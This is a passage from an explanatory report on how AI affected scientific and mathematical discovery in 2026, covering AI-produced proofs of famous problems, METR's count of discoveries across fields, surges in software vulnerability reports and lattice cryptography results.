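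Slow laboratory work can limit the gains from AI. Suppose a project takes ten months, six in the laboratory and four spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI cuts the four months to one, the project takes seven months. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take six, so the laboratory could finish at most 67% more projects a year.

Choosing better experiments could raise that limit. If one in 20 tested hypotheses is right, a laboratory that tests 100 a year makes five discoveries. If a model helped it choose well enough that one in ten was right, it would make ten with the same equipment. Cunningham's point applies here too, since thinking replaces some of the failed tests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) extends the problem of choosing to every stage of research, because simulations and model calls also cost money. It argues that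 the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, how much it costs to test and how much uncertainty the result would remove.

People still make most of these choices. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked for directions to explore, but when they developed a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

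AI may also be affecting which ideas scientists choose to test. About half of the people in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most reported broader research agendas in their fields. A preference for safe projects would raise the share of experiments that succeed but make surprises like argon less likely.

Even a laboratory that tested only correct ideas would have to wait for some of its results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up clinical trials by searching health records for suitable patients. That would shorten recruitment, but a trial of whether a drug prevents liver failure over five years would still have to follow patients for that long.

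## 2026: AI solves famous open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI made much faster progress in mathematics than in the laboratory sciences, where researchers may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Those problems had known answers, but the result persuaded mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them.

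The first open problems that models solved were small. By early 2026, AI had helped solve roughly 50 Erdős problems, most of which few people had seriously tried. In May, *An AI Just Solved a 1996 Erdős Problem* (2026) described a larger attempt, in which AI solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A computer checked every proof.

### The unit distance problem

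That same month OpenAI announced a solution to a problem that many people had tried. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found a good arrangement based on a square grid and conjectured that no other could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would never exceed n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero.

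eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a new general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics, produced the proof, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 Pro.

Erdős's arrangement relies on whole numbers that are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point in a large grid therefore has 16 neighbors at distance √65, each reached by moving 1 step along one axis and 8 along the other, or 4 and 7, in either direction along each axis. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1.

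The number 16 comes from factoring. In the Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi with i = √−1, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives four products, and rotating each product by quarter turns gives four versions of it. Each additional prime that splits this way doubles the number of neighbors. But these primes get larger, so the grid has to grow, and the number of neighbors grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

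The new construction replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. In a suitable system of size d, one small prime splits into d pairs of factors instead of one pair, which gives 2^d choices. Each number in the system corresponds to d points in the plane, and the construction plots only one of them. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with d. If, for example, there are n = 10^d points and each has 1.1^d neighbors, then each has about n^0.04 neighbors, a fixed power of n, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

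The construction works only if such systems exist for ever larger d, with the same small primes splitting each time and the numbers not becoming too sparse. Number theorists had known how to build them since the 1960s, but for purposes unrelated to distances between points. The proof is therefore a good example of connecting published ideas from distant fields.

### Counterexamples and a change of question

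By August AI had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns rules made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes the original. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the rule that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) undoes it. A counterexample is hard to find but easy to check by confirming that the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere and that the rule sends two different points to the same place.

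At about the same time, an internal OpenAI model solved ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which Aaronson discusses in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One problem, open since about 1999, was whether every group is sofic, and the model constructed one that isn't. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and reverse. It is sofic if shuffles of a large enough deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it, with errors on as small a share of the cards as one likes.

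In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) calls this group simple and easy to describe. Another of the ten results concerned games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. Yuen had spent a couple of years on this subject in graduate school.

An influential paper can discourage people from looking for a counterexample. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object that a 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Thomas Wolf had argued in 2025 that models fill gaps in human knowledge but don't challenge it. This case is some evidence against his view, though the AI may have ignored the paper rather than questioned it.

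Anthropic's result of 10 August is unusual because the model changed the question. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

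Claude gave up on the hypothesis and worked on what share of the zeros must be on the line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% are, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who thought the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one, but he saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as further evidence that AI can do research as well as solve problems people give it. Sumner hadn't requested this theorem, which supports Sutherland's view, but mathematicians had been raising the same percentage for decades, so Claude chose an existing question rather than inventing one.

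### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. In versions A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, while in versions C and D, some flows with a smooth outside force break down.

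OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof of statements C and D of the official problem description, which say that smooth solutions can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's total energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up until the speed becomes infinite. Large terms in the equations almost cancel, so the force can stay smooth throughout.

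An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, passed useful findings between groups, and moved agents from other problems to this one after the model solved a related problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

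Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 100 billion words. Someone who wrote 2,000 words a day for 50 years would produce about 36 million words, so it would take more than 2,500 such people to write that much. Claude's work on the zeta function used 31 million tokens, which is less than one of them would write. Evidently, not all famous problems require as much work as Navier–Stokes.

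The general strategy of using an outside force came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it over several years, and on 7 September Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used a variant, with heavy AI assistance, on three simpler equations. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains the method, which has four steps:

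1. Start with a smooth flow and the force that produces it.
2. Add a finer pattern of motion that almost satisfies the equations without any extra force.
3. Add the small force needed to make the new flow satisfy them exactly.
4. Repeat with ever finer patterns that appear ever closer to the moment of breakdown.

Suppose each round adds 1 to the top speed, while the extra force is 1/2 in the first round and halves in each round after that. After infinitely many rounds, the speed is infinite but the total extra force is 1. The real proofs also have to keep the force smooth, so its rates of change must shrink too.

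Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on such problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about them. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI also proved that a frictionless fluid can break down without an outside force, whereas Alpöge and Buckmaster had needed one. The model therefore did more than copy their result, though it's impossible to say how much it relied on earlier human ideas.

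Many experts cared more about the version without a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work for it. But on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that a flow can break down without any force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the pair used one of the approaches that experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies near it.

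Checking a theorem in Lean doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, and Astra silently corrected the mistake. They also found mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest one in Lean uses five. The theorem is still proved, but readers can't assume that the paper gives the argument Lean checked.

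### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above some fixed number less than 1. Before this, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), OpenAI's theorem excludes all zeros with real part above 7/8 for the zeta function and a large family of related functions. OpenAI also provided a Lean version covering the zeta function and many related functions.

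One can see why such a theorem amounts to a statement about cancellation. Let μ(n) be 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number is odd, and 0 if any prime appears twice. Then

1/ζ(s) = μ(1)/1^s + μ(2)/2^s + μ(3)/3^s + …

where ζ is the zeta function. At a zero of ζ, the left side is infinite. So anyone who can show that the right side stays finite in some region has shown that there are no zeros there.

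Whether it stays finite depends on how well the positive and negative values of μ cancel. If their total up to X never exceeds a constant times X^θ, the sum converges wherever the real part of s is above θ, and ζ has no zeros there. If the signs behaved like coin flips, θ could be any number above 1/2, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For X = 10^16, the total would then be around 10^8, while θ = 7/8 allows 10^14.

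*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives an alternative proof that ends this way. It expresses a positive multiple of a weighted sum, related to the one above, in terms of quantities it can bound separately. The weakest bound saves a factor of X^(1/600), which gives θ = 599/600. This factor is only about 1.06 at X = 10^16, but it grows without limit as X does. The author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it.

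Other work quickly built on the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) fed the 7/8 bound back into OpenAI's argument to remove some waste and get a stronger bound. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) used the AxiomProver system to extend a related proof to the zeta functions of all number fields. The hardest part was formalizing in Lean Kazhdan and Patterson's earlier work on metaplectic forms, a kind of highly symmetric function.

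Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof uncovered connections between existing concepts. Number theorists had expected a proof to need new ones. The proof drew partly on techniques of Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn's colleague Maksym Radziwiłł thought that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

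### Unique games and computing with little memory

Two other results in the October release settled central questions in theoretical computer science. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which one assigns colors to objects. Each rule covers two objects, and the color of either one determines the color the other must have. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it's easy to find, because one can guess the first color and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes much harder once a few rules must fail. Given enough colors, he proposed, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles in which only 1% can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that probably have no fast solution.

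The proof implies limits on many practical problems. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few intersections as possible while covering every street. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard.

The second result, L = BPL, means that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. For example, a program can find out whether a maze has a way out by wandering at random, remembering little more than its current position. Computer scientists already knew how to solve this problem without randomness. The new theorem extends this to every yes-or-no problem that such randomized programs can solve reliably.

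OpenAI released a Lean version of the Unique Games proof. Scott Aaronson reports in his October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is stronger evidence of originality than the problem's fame, because Moshkovitz knew what people had already tried.

### The Riemann hypothesis

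On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, made with an internal version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for a large family of related functions. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Reading it at one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would take more than eleven years.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers had checked the proof by the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false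 proof.

Alpöge had worked with Claude on the approach for months. In a note about the proof, Alpöge describes choosing a simplified setting that combined two ideas, then guiding Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude made much more progress from there.

The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for a version of the problem that involves polynomials instead of whole numbers. To find an upper limit on the number of points that satisfy an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 points. Repeated zeros can be found by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no exact equivalent of differentiation.

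Claude and Alpöge imitated the repeats with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts to study primes up to X, so studying primes up to a million would take about a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into three parts. First, the chains of theta lifts, together with other tools from modern number theory, show that a certain sum over primes stays below roughly x^(1/2) throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. Second, a zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sum above that bound somewhere in those stretches, so there can't be one. Third, the zeros of the zeta function are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so any zero to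 the left would have a matching zero to the right. Since there are none to the right, all the zeros must be on the line.

Within two weeks, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein but omits the proof of one essential bound. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize, whose rules predate such uses of AI.

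### Were the ideas new?

The unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs both contain important connections of the kind the 2023 question was about. Specialists already knew the published ideas each proof uses, but nobody had put them together in this way. Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was similar, but the reasoning in these proofs is far longer and their conclusions are certain.

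In June 2026 Grant Sanderson worried that a link between distant fields is by nature an improbable continuation of a text. The unit distance proof was already some evidence against this, and the autumn's results are stronger evidence. Early in the year, Tao described the typical AI solution of an Erdős problem as an obscure technique combined with another published result. In November his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Within a year, AI proofs had gone from combining two results to drawing on much of a field.

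Some proofs also contained something new, though originality varied across the year's results. Moshkovitz's judgment of the Unique Games construction and Maynard's of the zeta result support this, as does Claude's chain of √X theta lifts. The forced Navier–Stokes proof is a weaker case, because humans had already devised the approach of designing a force to cause the breakdown.

The order of the results roughly fits the training explanation, which predicted that constructions would come before general proofs. The unit distance arrangement, the Jacobian counterexample and the non-sofic group are all constructions, and they came before the proofs about every zero of the zeta function. The pattern isn't exact, because OpenAI's August results also included theorems about the limits of computation.

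### Posed problems and missing theories

People posed all the famous problems, which limits what the proofs show about the models' originality. By Toby Ord's measure, Riemann supplied the whole theorem in 1859 except for one bit, whether it was true. But the statement of the hypothesis includes nothing about theta lifts, just as the unit distance problem includes nothing about number systems of high degree. The models had to connect the problems to these ideas themselves, although they had a reason to look and a way to tell when they had succeeded because the problems were already posed.

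The need for expert guidance is a smaller limitation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential for the Riemann hypothesis, but such guidance wasn't generally required.

The length of the Riemann proof doesn't make it less certain. Torres also describes a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted on the day Alpöge's appeared. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether people can read it. But the Lean code doesn't give mathematicians an explanation they can use elsewhere.

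Tao (2026) stated this concern most sharply on 3 September, before any of the Navier–Stokes proofs appeared, warning that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Meteorologists don't need the theorem to forecast the weather, so for Tao the point of working on it was what mathematicians would learn along the way. OpenAI's forced solution partly confirmed this concern, since its method satisfied the official statement but could never settle the case most experts cared about.

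Other results from the year did lead to further work. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine found a more intuitive proof of Claude's result on zeros and then went further. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people would dig carefully to learn how it got there. In this case, Lamzouri could still work out the explanation afterwards.

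*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), published on 18 September, proposed that universities give academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as they have for new proofs. That would reward work like Lamzouri's. It might also give developers something besides correctness to train models on, although a computer can't check whether an explanation is illuminating the way it can check a proof.

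It is harder to judge whether these tools can also build theories. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people have said of chess. Unlike chess players, mathematicians can decide that a different goal would be more interesting. They do this all the time, but the 2026 results include few examples of a model doing it. One modest example is Claude's move from the Riemann hypothesis to counting zeros. Group theory took decades to prove useful after Galois, so a few months is too soon to conclude that models can't produce such concepts. The first candidates are the Unique Games construction and the long chains of theta lifts, which will count as more than steps in a proof if mathematicians start using them on other problems.

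## August 2026: A count of discoveries across fields

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham, who had distinguished knowledge-sharing from knowledge-creating models, and Nate Rush tried to measure whether people and models together were discovering more than before. They did the work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Famous proofs don't answer the question, because companies publicize their successes and some results might have come anyway. Cunningham and Rush instead collected public records that go back years, such as lists of software flaws and tables of world records, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

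This approach avoids arguments about single announcements. If a project reports ten flaws a year for a decade and then forty, something has changed, and nobody has to decide whether a particular flaw was original or whether a person or a model deserves the credit. But a change of slope doesn't show what caused it. Cunningham and Rush also chose January 2026 to have a concrete date, rather than deriving it from the data.

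### Software flaws

The clearest change was in finding vulnerabilities, programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. cURL, which transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL, which encrypts it, run on a huge number of devices.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
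| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The published credits mention AI for 15 of the 36 cURL flaws but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. These credits probably understate AI's role. In June cURL's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, wrote that basically all of the reports then waiting involved AI to some extent. Higher rewards can't explain the rise at cURL, because the project stopped paying for reports in February after receiving many invented ones, according to the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Reports later picked up again, and most of the new ones were good.

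Many of the flaws are minor. cURL rated 12 of the 15 AI-credited ones as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Attackers also aren't using new flaws as fast as people find them. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. That gap may narrow, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

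The rise at cURL continued in the autumn. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the 14 October release, and Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reported 13 more confirmed and about ten new reports a day. Together with METR's 36, that makes at least 71, more than the roughly 60 Stenberg had projected in June for the whole year. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November, 44 of them low severity.

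### Mathematics

Mathematicians post most of their new papers on the website arXiv. The number of new papers there in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. These counts measure writing more than discovery, because AI also makes weak papers easier to produce. The growth also varied greatly between branches of mathematics, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that the output of new arXiv authors has not really changed since language models appeared.

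Lists of famous problems are a better measure of discovery, but they provide few discoveries to count. Cunningham and Rush checked five lists and found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from a list by Stephen Smale. The other two were from Ben Green's list of 100 problems: Problem 44, which Liam Price solved with GPT-5.4 Pro, and the half of Problem 100 about whether every group is sofic.

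Mathematicians solved 13 problems on Green's list from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green's December 2025 revision, they and the models solved three, including one not credited to AI. At the old pace, three or more solutions in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight. Cunningham and Rush rightly called the evidence from the lists weak.

The Erdős problems are more numerous, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the paper cited on Thomas Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against using the site to measure how quickly people solve problems. Their data show more solutions in 2026, many of them by AI, but also an increase in 2024 that they can't explain, so a change of slope isn't necessarily due to AI.

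When METR published its count, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 26 years. AI then helped settle Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the probability of two in three months would be about 1 in 20,000. Both problems are also on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is part of the eighth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list.

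### Optimization records

METR also tracked seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, and none showed a clear acceleration by August. The most informative measure is of the chess program Stockfish, because every development version plays 20,000 games against the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 675 Elo points since 2013, or roughly 50 a year, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026. Its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

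In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size. Since October 2023, no one had broken the record for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia.

Speed gains in Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as airline schedules, are weaker evidence because the figures end in 2025 and can't show whether anything changed in 2026. Its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 improved its speed by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%.

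The seventh measure has since changed substantially. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations when n is large enough. The textbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians had been lowering the best known value of ω since 1969, but six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.3713, at which doubling n multiplies the work by about 5.2.

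Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI's models lowered the record exponent below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. This drop was about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, worked out the method in a form other researchers could study. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

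Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was surprised that ω is greater than 2, and even more surprised by the proof. The same post describes another OpenAI result from that day, a nearly exact count of the basic operations a Fourier transform needs. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N operations for N numbers. The new bound is close to N times the square root of log N.

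These results overturn METR's conclusion about the exponent but not its conclusion about working software. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. METR had grouped the exponent with engineering records, but it is a mathematical result, and it improved when the other mathematical results did. METR's *Notes*, whose entries run to 16 November, lists no update to the count, so it is unclear whether Stockfish and the others have sped up since August.

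### Cryptography in November and December

Some important results are hard to include in a count. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. In July Anthropic had also published an attack on HAWK, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as the only lattice-based scheme among nine candidates for additional US signature standards.

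A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Many lattice-based cryptographic systems hide a secret list of numbers in equations that contain small random errors. The errors prevent anyone from finding the secret with school algebra, and nobody knows a practical method that works, even on a large quantum computer. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with a repeating structure, which makes them faster but may give an attacker something to exploit.

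One of the four papers does exploit it, with an algorithm for quantum computers. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,024 and base-2 logarithms, that is 2^100, compared with 2^1,024 for a method that takes 2^n steps. These figures leave out constants, which are enormous.

At the sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimates that it would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The attack gains most as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography. CIRG expects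 somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will make it practical. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating structure.

These four papers would add nothing to a list of vulnerabilities, because they don't break anything in use, while each minor flaw in cURL would add one entry. They would add four or more entries to a list of theorems. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Those reports would make it possible to calculate a success rate.

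On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so nobody outside can yet place the findings on a timeline. Any count of public discoveries missed them for weeks or months.

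### Why some fields sped up more than others

Cunningham and Rush suggest four possible reasons for the uneven pattern: spending, difficulty, disclosure and the quality of the data.

Companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free model use for finding and fixing them. Extra effort also uncovered more flaws in cURL. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools could find nothing more. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company Aisle then found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort is describing Aisle's own product, but cURL confirmed dozens of flaws in October, which suggests that many did remain.

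Spending is a poor explanation for the flat rate of new optimization records, though. TTT-Discover beat several records in January at about $500 a run. At that price, other records should have started falling faster, and Cunningham and Rush were puzzled that they hadn't.

Part of the answer may be that a record is harder to move than a count. If people and models look for flaws twice as hard, they may find nearly twice as many. But an attempt at a record counts only if it beats every earlier attempt. If all attempts are independent and equally good, the expected number of records in n attempts is

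1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 attempts and 8.2 for 2,000. Doubling the number of attempts therefore adds less than one record. Real contestants build on earlier records and so do better than this, but a flat series of records can still hide a large increase in work. Old programs such as Stockfish may also have few large improvements left.

The December disclosure shows that companies keep important discoveries secret, in this case for security. They may also do so for profit. Cunningham argues that new knowledge is worth most to whoever has it alone, so AI companies will tend to use it themselves or license it to partners. Secrecy could well explain missing discoveries about how to train AI cheaply. It is a much less plausible explanation for missing improvements to Stockfish, which is free and which anyone can improve.

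Poor data could hide a change in some fields. AI agents gathered and analyzed METR's data, and although Cunningham and Rush checked it, they expect some mistakes remain. But Stockfish has some of the best data and shows no acceleration, so poor data can't be the whole explanation either.

### The explanations compared with the count

The theory that models lacked practice against a checker predicts progress where checking is fast, which fits vulnerabilities and mathematics. A researcher can often confirm a flaw by making the program crash, and Lean can confirm a proof. The optimization records are a problem for this theory because they have had automatic scoring for years. Scoring can be harder than it looks, though. Gaining one Elo point raises Stockfish's expected score against an equal opponent by about 0.14 percentage points, while luck typically shifts the result of 20,000 games by about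 0.3 points. Even so, fast checking clearly isn't enough by itself to speed up discovery.

Two other explanations fit the count worse. Models' weights were still fixed, so continual learning doesn't explain the rise in reported flaws any better than it explained the proofs. A lack of laboratories can't explain the flat records, since improving a chess program requires only a computer. METR left out laboratory science because a single number can't capture progress in most of it, so the count doesn't show whether biology and chemistry lag behind.

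People had overlooked dozens of flaws in cURL, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, which gives the unfair-comparison argument some support. But people didn't become worse at finding flaws in 2026, so the argument can't explain the change in slope.

Poor research taste fits the evidence better. Stenberg's slides describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security. Maintainers have to judge that themselves, which takes hours or days per report. So models can contribute a lot without much taste, as long as someone else picks out the results that matter.

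The vulnerability figures also support the argument that models made few discoveries because nobody had asked for them, since the figures rose once many people used models to search the same programs. But every series in the count records the result of a deliberate search for a flaw, a proof or a better score, so none of them would include a connection that a model made without being asked.

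## 2026: Does AI research need discovery or mostly engineering?

In METR's count, AI sped up mathematics but not work on improving the chess program Stockfish. AI research includes both kinds of work. Some of it resembles Stockfish development, in which people test many small changes and keep the ones that help, and some depends on an idea nobody has had. If the small changes are enough, companies could automate most AI research with models that rarely have original ideas.

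A project to improve a language model has roughly five stages. Someone picks a question, such as whether a model could learn as much from half the text, then designs an experiment, writes the code, and runs it on a small model. If the change helps, the company tries it on a large model, which can take months and a great deal of computing power.

Models do best at the coding part of AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. In the tests of research taste, models had also become good at designing experiments when results could be scored quickly, but they were worse at interpreting results and choosing questions. Scaling up is slow for everyone, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

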